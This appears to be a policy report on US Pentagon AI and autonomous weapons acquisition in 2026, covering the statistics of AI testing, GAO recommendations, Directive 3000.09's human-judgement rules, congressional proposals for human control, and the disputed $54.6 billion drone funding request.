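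AI models are also harder to test than guns. Engineers who have fired a gun at minus 20 degrees and at plus 40 can use physics to make a reasonable guess about its behaviour at 10. They can't do that for a model that learned to mark vehicles from summer desert footage, which may do well in light snow and then fail on a muddy road because of the tracks. Opponents make this worse, since they will look for the model's errors and exploit them with netting, paint or decoys. Anti-aircraft gunners faced countermeasures too, but a cheap one that works against one copy of a model will probably work against every copy.

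Results also depend on the operators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model finds 95 of 100 trucks. Analysts who check the footage carefully catch four of the five it missed, bringing the total to 99. Analysts who are busy, or who have come to trust the tool, check nothing, so the total stays at 95. A test of the model alone would miss this difference, which is why CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system may not match its performance in operations.

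Pentagon officials admit much of this on their web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, which describes the methods as still emerging and many AI components as difficult to test comprehensively. Even so, Douglas Schmidt, then director of the testing office, approved the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that the office has still failed to adapt its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

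General-purpose models are hard to test before purchase because nobody can list everything that staff will ask of them. Failure is also harder to judge than it is for a rifle, which either jams or fires. Two experienced officers could disagree about whether a two-page intelligence summary has failed, since the answer may depend on which omission mattered to the commander who read it.

### How many trials are enough

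In 1997, GAO noted that the testing office often asked the military services for more test repetitions than they had planned. More repetitions make results more reliable but also cost more, which explains both the office's requests and the services' irritation.

Suppose testers want to show that a system succeeds at least 99 percent of the time. They run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true success rate were *R*, the chance of such a clean run would be *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *Rⁿ*. Testers usually want that chance to be 5 percent or less, which they call 95 percent confidence. So they need

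*Rⁿ* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(*R*)

For *R* = 0.99 this gives 298.07, so they need 299 trials. One failure along the way pushes the number up sharply.

| Success rate to show, at 95 percent confidence | Trials with no failure | Trials if one fails | Days at ten trials a day, with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 29 | 46 | 3 |
| 99 percent | 299 | 473 | 30 |
| 99.9 percent | 2,995 | 4,742 | 300 |

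The Army accepted one M16 jam in 1,001 rounds, which is roughly the bottom row of the table, and testers can fire 3,000 rounds quickly at a range. Three thousand realistic trials of a targeting tool are much harder to run, because each needs an analyst, a fresh scene and someone who knows the right answer. Testers also can't cut one long video into 299 frames and count each as a trial, because a model that misses a truck in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If they want to show 99 percent reliability in each of six combinations of weather and terrain, they need 299 trials for each, or 1,794 in total.

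Good systems can also fail the test. One with a true success rate of 99.5 percent, comfortably above the requirement, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. When programme managers complain that testers keep asking for more evidence, sometimes their system does meet the requirement but they cannot prove it.

Hegseth's deadline for new models is 30 days. At ten trials a day, showing 99 percent reliability would take all 30 days and leave no time to fix anything. Showing 99.9 percent would take 300 days, by which time the company may have replaced the model more than once. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said of four contracts for large AI models that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had allowed (DefenseScoop, *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*).

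Testers don't always have to start again, though. If a company changes only the map display, the evidence on how well the model spots trucks still holds, although the new display could change what analysts notice. If the company changes the model, testers can run the old and new versions on the same stored inputs, which a computer could do overnight. If the two versions agree on all 2,000 inputs, the formula above lets testers be 95 percent confident that the versions disagree less than 0.15 percent of the time on inputs of that kind. The new version's failure rate can exceed the old one's by no more than the rate of disagreement. So if 299 clean trials had shown, with 95 percent confidence, that the old version fails less than 1 percent of the time, testers could be at least 90 percent confident that the new one fails less than 1.15 percent of the time.

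This shortcut works only if the stored inputs resemble what troops now face, and they don't include the enemy's new camouflage. It also works badly for models that write, because two good answers to the same question rarely match word for word. A company's newest general-purpose model is often a replacement for the old one, with new strengths and new mistakes, so much of the old evidence no longer applies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a standing set of shared tasks that the Pentagon would run on every model. That would reduce the work of repeated testing and leave testers time for trials with people.

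### GAO's case for testing early

GAO's own remedy is to stop leaving tests until the end. For *Weapon Systems Testing*, its December 2025 report, GAO compared Pentagon policy with the habits of companies that bring complicated products to market quickly. It took four practices from its earlier work on those companies:

- Involve testers while managers are still planning the programme.
- Test in repeated cycles, starting with a first version that does just enough to be useful.
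- Give testers "digital twins", virtual copies that engineers keep current with data from the real product, and "digital threads", the shared records behind them.
- Get feedback from users throughout.

The auditors then looked for these practices in four Pentagon-wide policies and in those of the Army, Navy and Air Force. They left out guidance, because programme managers are free to ignore it. They also visited three test organisations and read the plans of eight programmes, including the F-35 fighter, but eight programmes are too few to generalise from.

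Policy for the software pathway and for urgent purchases already contained some of the practices. Policy for the standard process and the middle tier mostly did not, and the Pentagon planned to spend about $2.3 trillion on 79 major programmes under the standard process and $44.5 billion on 20 in the middle tier. The criticism therefore applies less to a stand-alone AI tool than to AI inside a new aircraft. Officials in nearly half of the eight programmes said they had not asked testers for input on their acquisition strategy, which can cause delays. Air Force testers depended on acquisition officials to secure a contractor's data and models through the contract, and they described cases in which getting them took an extra year of negotiation.

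GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine". Managers promise too much at the start, tests expose the flaws years later, and the delay looks like the testers' fault. If tests on an early version had found the same flaws, engineers could have changed a design instead of a finished product. GAO reported in 1985, for example, that the Navy's F/A-18 fighters needed expensive refits because operational testers found problems after production had begun.

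The reasoning is persuasive, but GAO hasn't measured the saving. When the Pentagon asked it to estimate the costs and benefits of its recommendations, GAO replied that the Pentagon should weigh the costs itself. GAO's evidence comes largely from commercial firms, which can usually try a product on willing customers who aren't in combat.

Having testers work in programme teams also conflicts somewhat with the thinking behind the 1983 law. In 1997, GAO called independence the foundation of the testing office's effectiveness and listed the office's growing role in programme teams among the trends that could strain that independence. A tester who has helped plan a programme for three years may find it harder to fail that programme. Having some testers work inside the programme and others judge the result would ease the problem but would require more staff.

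GAO made 13 recommendations. In twelve, it asked the defense secretary and the three service secretaries to write the practices into testing and related policies. The last would require programmes to include testers' advice in their acquisition strategies. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which would have had the Navy require formal agreements for continuing user feedback. The Navy answered that its policy already directs programmes to work with fleet operators. The Navy and the Pentagon also objected that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays, and GAO reworded the report to make clear that it blamed a combination of causes, including problems found late.

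All 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026, according to GAO. The Pentagon and the services gave target dates between the end of 2026 and January 2028 for all but one, which the Navy had rejected. The last of these policies is due two years after Hegseth signed the AI strategy. In its annual audit in June 2026, GAO still found programmes that had started with immature technology.

### Are speed and governance opposites?

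*Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a law article from George Washington University, uses GAO's reasoning to attack the January 2026 AI strategy. It mainly argues that Hegseth treats any gain in governance as a loss of speed, and vice versa. By letting a board waive checks as "blockers", he makes oversight an exception that somebody has to argue for rather than the default.

The article's most original point is that Hegseth's new freedom requires more judgement from acquisition staff when their capacity to exercise it has shrunk. The Pentagon has been losing these staff to retirements, buyouts and layoffs, and deciding which test a programme can safely skip takes more skill than following a checklist.

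In an interview for WashingtonExec, a trade publication, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at the same university, asked "which testing, documentation and certification baselines survive" as contractors compress their schedules (Kirkland, 2026, *Professor*). She observed that the strategy provides for waivers but mentions no compensating controls. Such a control, which would take an afternoon to write into a waiver, might let a programme skip a three-month trial if it starts with 200 users, keeps a record of every answer, and loses its permission after 90 days unless someone has reviewed the record.

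The zero-sum charge is only partly fair. Some tests do cause delays, as the 300-day figure shows, and a security form that repeats another office's form protects nobody. Hegseth also wants constant experiments with troops, which could produce good evidence if someone independent examined the results. But early testing saves time when it prevents a late redesign, so it is wrong to call it a blocker in those cases, and the strategy doesn't help the waiver board tell useful checks from useless ones. Congress has asked for something more systematic. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 includes a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

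### What improvement in use can and cannot replace

Supporters of the strategy reply that no test range reproduces a war, that enemies change their methods faster than testers can write reports, and that troops may die waiting for a better tool. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) describes the culture Hegseth wants as "test, fail, adjust". According to FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), the decisive part of the plan is faster approval, so that compliance no longer prevents the military from learning through use. Even the testing office shares part of this view. In its slides, DOT&E (2024) predicts that the side that can improve its software most "rapidly & reliably" will have the advantage in future wars.

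The M16 gives this reply some support, because engineers improved a bad weapon during a war. The Army fitted the rifles with a new buffer that slowed the rate of fire, and *Time* reported that they then jammed about once in 4,000 shots, a quarter of the rate the Army allowed. But engineers had been replacing buffers for nine months by then, and in close fighting a single jam could kill the man holding the rifle.

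A soldier knows at once when his rifle jams and can report it. Errors in a tool that proposes targets are harder to notice, so someone has to look for them, which is testing even if it goes by another name in the strategy.

A small release can satisfy much of what both camps want. In the earlier invented example, three months of immediate use of a targeting tool bring 300 units of benefit but 1,000 units of expected harm that a test would have prevented, so giving it to everyone at once means an expected net loss of 700 units. If harm and benefit both rise in proportion to the number of users, giving it to 1 percent of them cuts the expected loss to 7 units, and the Pentagon still gains three months of experience under real conditions. It learns little from that experience, though, unless someone who doesn't answer to the programme's manager checks the tool's output against what was actually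 there.

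## The case for funding only systems that people can control

A drone that hits the right target 99 times in 100 might satisfy advocates of proof before purchase, but advocates of human control would still ask who chose the targets and whether that person could have called off the attack. They want the Pentagon to settle this before it buys, partly because engineers can fairly cheaply add a stop command, a clear display and a record of what the software did if the weapon is still being designed. Once the Pentagon owns 10,000 drones without a stop command, a commander in the middle of a battle has to use them as they are or do without them.

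People who share this view disagree about how much to forbid. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Once activated, these weapons can select and engage targets without further action by a person. Supporters of a ban worry about malfunctions, about who would answer for a wrongful killing, and about compliance with two principles of the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians, and proportionality forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians for the military advantage expected. A program might learn to tell a tank from a bus, but the military advantage of destroying the tank depends on the commander's aims at the time.

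Countries have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. They decide by consensus, so a few unwilling governments can block a treaty. The United States does not support a ban. In 2023 it instead issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

Several members of Congress, most of them Democrats, accept autonomous weapons but want the conditions written into law. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged lawmakers to include such conditions in the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act. The Trump administration relies on internal rules, which the Pentagon can revise as the technology changes. Sellers can also try to set limits by contract, as the AI company Anthropic did.

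### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main internal rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers the design, purchase, testing and use of lethal and non-lethal weapons with autonomous functions. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon. The last exclusion is large because it takes in stand-alone software that recommends targets but does not fire at them.

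The directive separates autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. Suppose an officer sees six tanks on a road and sends a drone to destroy them. The drone may steer itself and time its own attack, but it is semi-autonomous because she chose those six tanks. If she instead tells it to destroy any tank of that model in the valley, it is autonomous, because a type of tank does not count as a "specific target group". The same drone could do both jobs with different settings, and a weapon with both modes needs the approvals for autonomous weapons.

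Designers of both kinds must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls the term flexible and says the right level differs between weapons and situations. People must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they do not have to control it by hand. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", although a news outlet had reported that official policy required one.

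Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had not made clear what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. This is a fair criticism of the phrase, but the directive is firmer elsewhere. Tests must give enough confidence that a weapon works against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and that it completes its attack within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must break off the attack or prompt the operator for input. Operators must be able to see its status and switch its functions on and off. Testers can check all of these requirements, even though reasonable officers could disagree about what is "appropriate".

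### Two reviews and the ways around them

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. They are joined by the under secretary for research and engineering, now Emil Michael, for the first review and by the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

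At the first review, officials examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal opinion. By the second, trials must have shown that operators can exercise judgement with the weapon and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. If the officials refuse approval, the directive's flow chart ends with "Do not develop or field the system." The military services are also supposed to consider supporting only weapons that meet the directive's standards.

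The second review applies to any operational use of a weapon, however the Pentagon bought it, including through rapid acquisition routes. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, though, so a team can try a prototype with troops before that review.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from both reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that operators supervise while they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only objects, such as missiles, as targets;
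- weapons that operators supervise while they defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same limit on targets;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

An approved weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. If engineers retrain a model every month, somebody has to decide each time whether the change is large enough to require a new review. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need".

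Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. In 2023, Breaking Defense reported on a Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had been reviewed, either because none had qualified or because the Pentagon had granted waivers. Later statements were more ambiguous. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons, and its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming.

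A review requirement can affect funding even if no project goes through the review. Lawfare reports that some Pentagon leaders saw the older directive as a de facto barrier to developing autonomous systems. They may have dropped projects, good or bad, before anyone submitted them for review, which would leave little trace in the public record.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The Pentagon did not change the directive in 2025. In late March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the January 2023 revision as the latest. Trump's June memorandum set a 3 September deadline for an update and requires a review every year afterwards. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a late-July commentary in Just Security, discussed what the update should contain.

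No new version appears to have become public by early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Hegseth must explain any change to the defence committees within 30 days, but that law does not require him to tell the public.

The White House memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and Trump did not order looser reviews. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was still worried, and asked Hegseth in a letter that month how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He had some reason to ask, because the two senior reviews are required by a directive rather than a statute, so Michael's Barrier Removal Board could waive them.

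### What Congress proposed for fiscal 2027

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put the reviews into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the text to a bill by senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee also took substantial parts from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted the combined text.

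The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It then spelled out what this means for a system's design:

- human operators can supervise it;
- they can intervene or end its action;
- a fail-safe lets them take manual control;
- they receive adequate monitoring data;
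- it keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

Systems would also have to comply with the law of war and Pentagon policy. The testing office would check that they work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee also proposed a repository for failures and near misses, and a ban on using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

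*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly's provision would effectively override Trump's order if it became law. This is right for the features the provision lists, because a Pentagon directive cannot cancel a statute. But campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons would get little from the provision, which would neither ban them nor require a person to approve each shot, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Kelly voted against the bill, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's lack of transparency, but the committee approved it by 18 votes to 9.

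The House committee wrote a less detailed version, which would tell the Pentagon to update the directive itself and to consider many of the same issues. It would go well beyond the present directive by extending the rules to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

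The war with Iran provides a reason to extend the rule beyond weapons. After a missile attack on a school there killed 175 people, most of them girls, the technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that the Maven Smart System had selected the building from outdated information. If he is right, a rule about weapons alone would not have covered the problem, which arose before anyone launched the missile.

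The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the House bill and the committee's own. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers released versions that day. The bill still needed final votes and the president's signature.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the negotiated bill, has sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy in uncrewed vessels. The section headings in its procurement and research titles list no general rule on human control. Lawmakers could have put one in a later title, so these headings do not show whether the Senate committee's rules survived.

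### Which rules can stop a purchase

Suppose the Army wants to spend $100 million on autonomous drones that lack a reliable stop command. Congress or the Pentagon could respond with several kinds of rule.

| Rule | Real example | Effect on the $100 million order |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on money | The negotiated bill's limit on funds for research with certain universities | Stops it until the Army meets the condition |
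| Certification | The directive's two senior reviews | Stops it until the named officials approve or someone grants a waiver |
| Reporting duty | Notice to Congress of waivers under the directive | Does not stop it, but may lead Congress to cut later orders |
| Prohibition | The Senate committee's ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Stops it only if the ban covers these drones |

A funding condition is the hardest to evade, because the Army cannot lawfully sign the contract until it has fixed the stop command. Congress can apply the condition to all of the money or only part of it. If Congress held back $25 million, the Army could still buy three-quarters of the drones without fixing the command.

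How strict a certification is depends on who signs it. The officials who review autonomous weapons work under a secretary who wants the military to adopt them rapidly, and the deputy secretary can waive review of a weapon. Congress could make the process stricter by giving the decision to the testing office or by removing the waiver.

Reports cannot block a contract, but they can give the committees information that the public lacks. The Pentagon must notify Congress of waivers and changes to the directive, and must also report annually through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. An appropriator who learns from an annual report that the Army waived a review can cut the next year's funding, though the first drones may be in use by then.

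The nuclear ban is absolute but may affect few purchases, because it covers only how a system is used. The Pentagon could still buy a general-purpose model capable of giving launch advice. The Senate committee's design rules would affect more products, because a drone without a way to end its attack would break the law. However, the rules as the Arms Control Association describes them do not automatically cut off funds, so the Pentagon's own reviewers would be largely responsible for enforcement. Appropriators could add a cut-off to the separate spending bill, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had in draft in mid-November.

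Withholding legal authority gives Congress less control over the Pentagon than withholding money. Hegseth is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a full combatant command needs a statute. But the officials in charge wrote on 30 November that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

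### The law of war, rivals and swarms

Opponents of new limits reply that the law already binds commanders. The directive requires anyone who authorises or operates these weapons to obey the law of war, and Trump's memorandum keeps commanders accountable for their use of AI. The Senate committee's demand that systems comply with international law therefore adds little. Its demand for targeting records adds more, because investigators of a wrongful strike would need them to determine whether the commander was reckless or the software selected a target she had no reason to expect. Commanders also have a legal duty to halt an unlawful attack, but they may be unable to do so if the weapon has no stop command.

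Trump's memorandum also asserts that competitors use autonomous systems "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". A treaty would be hard to verify, since a drone that waits for permission can look exactly like one that doesn't, and an opponent could switch a drone from one mode to the other with a software update. These are serious objections to a ban that only some countries obey. They are much weaker objections to clear displays and targeting records, which give an enemy little advantage and help troops avoid hitting their own side.

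American officials also argued in a 2018 government paper that autonomy could spare civilians, because automated identification and tracking can make strikes more accurate. That may be true of some weapons, but the Pentagon would need the realistic trials that the directive requires to find out which.

The argument from swarms is largely about time. If a ship's crew detects 40 drones 3 kilometres away, approaching at 50 metres a second, it has 60 seconds to respond. An operator who needs five seconds to approve each shot can approve 12, so 28 drones get through even if every shot hits. The ship could therefore sink if a person had to approve every shot. Neither the directive nor the Senate committee's text requires this, and the directive exempts this kind of defence from senior review as long as operators supervise it and can stop it. The argument also doesn't support a weapon that searches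 a town for people to attack, since an officer may have hours to choose the target.

Jamming is a harder problem for the Senate committee's approach. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons could operate where communications are poor or cut off, which is a large part of their appeal. An operator who has lost contact with a drone cannot supervise it or call it back. Under the directive, the designer can address this in advance by limiting the drone's operating time and area and making it break off when it reaches those limits. The Pentagon could still buy drones for jammed battlefields if the committee's words "intervention or termination" allow such preset limits, but if they require a live connection, the rule would exclude the weapons that commanders most want there.

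## The case for steady annual funding: Congress and the $54.6 billion drone request

The senators who write the defence spending bill judge how much the Pentagon wants a weapon partly by how it asks for the money. To get money in the base budget, the Pentagon has to rank the weapon against others, explain the cost, and return a year later to show what it bought. Asking for one-time money through reconciliation avoids much of this. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee argued that progress on drones, munitions and other priorities depends on "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases", and that one-time money alone would achieve none of it.

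Republicans lead the committee, so this criticism is not simply opposition to President Trump. Senate appropriators had warned in June against relying on another reconciliation bill, as Novelly reported in *‘A terrible risk’* (2026). The Congressional Research Service quotes Representative Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, advising Air Force officials to put "your priority needs" in the base budget or a supplemental, an extra spending bill for urgent costs. In a statement on Capitol Releases, a senator said budget officials had treated reconciliation "like a shell game" for fiscal 2026 and left the defence subcommittee to deal with the shortfalls.

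The economic argument is that companies need to count on future orders before they build factories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can build a drone factory for $200 million and earns $50 million from each year of Pentagon orders. It needs four years of orders to recover its money, so it won't build the factory if it can count on only one. The committee made this point about missiles, calling the Pentagon's request for $43.4 billion in one-time money to start multiyear contracts "at best, a contradiction in terms".

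Annual funding also gives Congress a regular chance to stop a mistake. An appropriator who approved 10,000 drones last year can ask how many arrived, how many worked and why the price rose, and can cut the next request if the answers are poor. The Pentagon has less reason to answer if it already has five years of funding.

Appropriators have their own interest in steady annual funding, because their power comes from the annual bill. The United States Studies Centre's *Trump, Congress and the battle for the defence budget* describes a wider contest in which the White House has used legal and budgetary tactics to try to take control of spending from lawmakers of both parties.

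### The Pentagon's case for large, flexible sums

Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney, the Pentagon's director for force structure and resources, told reporters in April 2026 that drones and the defences against them now change "in a timeframe of weeks", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. This makes large orders risky. If the Pentagon bought 50,000 drones in September because its money was about to expire, an enemy might learn to jam them by November. With several years to commit the money, the Pentagon could buy 5,000, watch how they performed and then order a different model.

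Jules Hurst, then the acting budget chief, made a version of this argument when he said the Pentagon tries to use reconciliation for technology "that's changing quickly", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. (DAWG is short for the Autonomous Warfare Group.) He also said a Pentagon loan office might hold some of its one-time money for later years if it found few good opportunities.

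Annual funding is also less steady than the Senate committee suggests. The military spent all of fiscal 2025 under a stopgap, as the committee complains, and fiscal 2026 began with a 43-day shutdown. By contrast, the Pentagon has until the end of fiscal 2029 to commit its 2025 reconciliation money, according to CSIS, and a stopgap neither renews nor cancels that money. If the Pentagon used the money to sign a five-year contract, the company could build its $200 million factory with more confidence than if it depended on Congress passing a bill every autumn.

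Appropriators have given the Pentagon only some of the flexibility it wants in annual bills. In the fiscal 2026 bill, they merged more than a dozen Army budget lines, which makes it easier to move money between similar projects. But they refused other flexible funding powers and discouraged the Pentagon from asking again, according to Defense Daily's *Appropriators Don’t Grant Army’s Full Agile Funding Push, ‘Discourage’ Future Requests*. Officials who expect to change plans mid-year therefore have good reason to prefer one-time money.

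### What went wrong with Replicator

The Pentagon had already tried to buy drones quickly without a budget line. In August 2023, the Biden administration launched Replicator and promised to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years, mainly to counter China. By 2025 the programme was "limping along", according to Defense One's commentary *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*. The commentary doesn't give the number of drones troops had received by the August 2025 deadline, so it is unclear how far Replicator fell short.

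According to the commentary, the drones that officials chose for Replicator had persistent technical faults, worked badly with existing command systems, and cost too much and took too long to build in the numbers needed. Many of the proposed systems turned out to be unfinished or only concepts. Officials also failed to buy software that could direct large swarms of different drones. Because Replicator had no budget line of its own, they had to keep moving money from other programmes, while Congress complained that it could not see the drones' lifetime costs.

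Of Replicator's problems, only the missing budget line directly supports the Senate appropriators. A budget line would have spared officials from repeatedly searching for money and given Congress a price to examine, but it would not have made an unfinished drone ready. Advocates of testing before buying can reasonably say that earlier tests would have helped more. Replicator is also a difficult example for advocates of speed, since officials picked ready-made drones to meet a short deadline and still ran into trouble.

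The Autonomous Warfare Group, which some official documents call the Defense Autonomous Working Group, absorbed Replicator in late 2025. Hurst described it as a "pathfinder" that tests companies' drones and the software that coordinates them, and gives the companies live feedback, while the military services run many of the programmes. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) calls it a little-known office that works with US commandos.

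The group is interested in software in response to one of Replicator's failures. Defense One cites the example of Shield AI, which will integrate its Hivemind piloting software into the low-cost LUCAS drone. If the same software can run on many cheap drones, the Pentagon can replace a drone that an enemy has learned to defeat without having to develop the software again.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring military drone operations together, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Officials have since set deadlines for the command, but it is uncertain whether the group will survive as a separate office or keep control of its budget.

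### From $225.9 million to $54.6 billion

The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 242 times as much and 3.6 percent of its $1.5 trillion request. Bloomberg Government reported that this appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

To commit $54.6 billion in a year, the group would have to sign about $150 million of contracts every day, or its whole 2026 budget every 36 hours. Defense One doubts that the group has enough contracting officers, lawyers and managers for this. Spread over five years, the money would come to about $11 billion a year, still 48 times the 2026 budget, although the military services would do much of the work.

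Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion request, or 1.8 percent, was in the base budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill that Congress had not written. Defense One calls the group's money a "permanent, software-focused funding line", but that description fits only the $1 billion in the base budget.

Some sources give the request as $53.6 billion because they leave out the $1 billion in the base budget. Hurst used that figure when he briefed reporters, describing it as money for autonomy, drone platforms and "contested logistics", which means supplying forces under attack. He listed a further $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighters. The two sums make up the roughly $75 billion that Bloomberg Government reported for drones and defences against them. Forecast International's *How Congress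 Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) lists the full $54.6 billion among the losses if Congress passes no reconciliation bill, although the group's $1 billion in the base request would be unaffected.

The base request alone was more than four times the group's 2026 budget, but the Pentagon had room to ask for more. According to Forecast International, the annual request was about $242 billion larger than the fiscal 2026 base budget, while the group's part grew by less than $1 billion. This is the strongest evidence for the Senate appropriators. Pentagon leaders presented drones as central to future wars, yet when they had to rank them against ships, aircraft and pay within a fixed total, they put almost everything else first. Hurst's defenders could answer that he divided the money this way because he expected a reconciliation bill, but he would then have made the group's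 growth depend on an uncertain vote.

Congress also learned little about what the money would buy. Whitney said the Pentagon had requested research funding because the group was developing "incremental capability" and would not keep buying one fixed design. Hurst said at the same briefing that the drone and counter-drone money was "all going into existing systems and technologies". Both statements could be true if the group improves existing drones in small steps, but an appropriator would want to know the split between finished drones and experiments. CSIS found that about 70 percent of the Pentagon's reconciliation request was for defence-wide accounts, with limited public information on what they would support. It concluded that this gives the secretary's office considerable flexibility but makes oversight harder.

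### The money in Congress by December 2026

No committee's annual bill came close to the $54.6 billion. The table separates money the group received from sums in requests and drafts.

| Stage | Sum for the group | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | Received |
| Fiscal 2027 request, base budget | $1 billion | Congress had not enacted a full-year defence bill |
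| Fiscal 2027 request, reconciliation | $53.6 billion | Congress had not passed a bill |
| House appropriations bill, June 2026 | $1 billion | Through committee |
| Senate appropriations draft, November 2026 | An "additional" $3 billion | Committee draft |

The House figure comes from the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), which matches the base request and adds $1.4 billion for a counter-drone task force. The Senate Appropriations Committee included its $3 billion in a $6.2 billion package for drones and counter-drone systems but doesn't state the group's total. The total would be $4 billion if the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the base request. But the committee also says it spread the package across the military services, so the group might not control all of that money.

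The Senate committee had to take money from other things to make room for these additions, because it moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into a bill about $25 million smaller than the Pentagon's annual request. For example, it paid for several ships in instalments to free money for munitions and other priorities. Its bill has $42 billion for shipbuilding, compared with $56.7 billion in the House bill.

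The choices the committee made give a fairly good picture of its own ranking.

| Priority | One-time request | Annual funding in the Senate draft | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions contracts lasting several years | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion | 93 percent |
| Golden Dome, a missile defence programme | $17.1 billion | $9.4 billion | 55 percent |
| Autonomous Warfare Group | $53.6 billion | $3 billion | 6 percent |

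If annual funding is the test of a priority, the committee ranks munitions far above the drone group. Its reasons were probably practical. The munitions are mostly established designs, while the Pentagon had given few details of what the group would buy, and the committee warns elsewhere against long contracts for programmes without mature designs. Golden Dome is a closer comparison to the drone group, because the Pentagon also put nearly all of the programme's money in the reconciliation request. Lawrence reported in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (2026) that the committee said this reliance "threatens" the programme's success.

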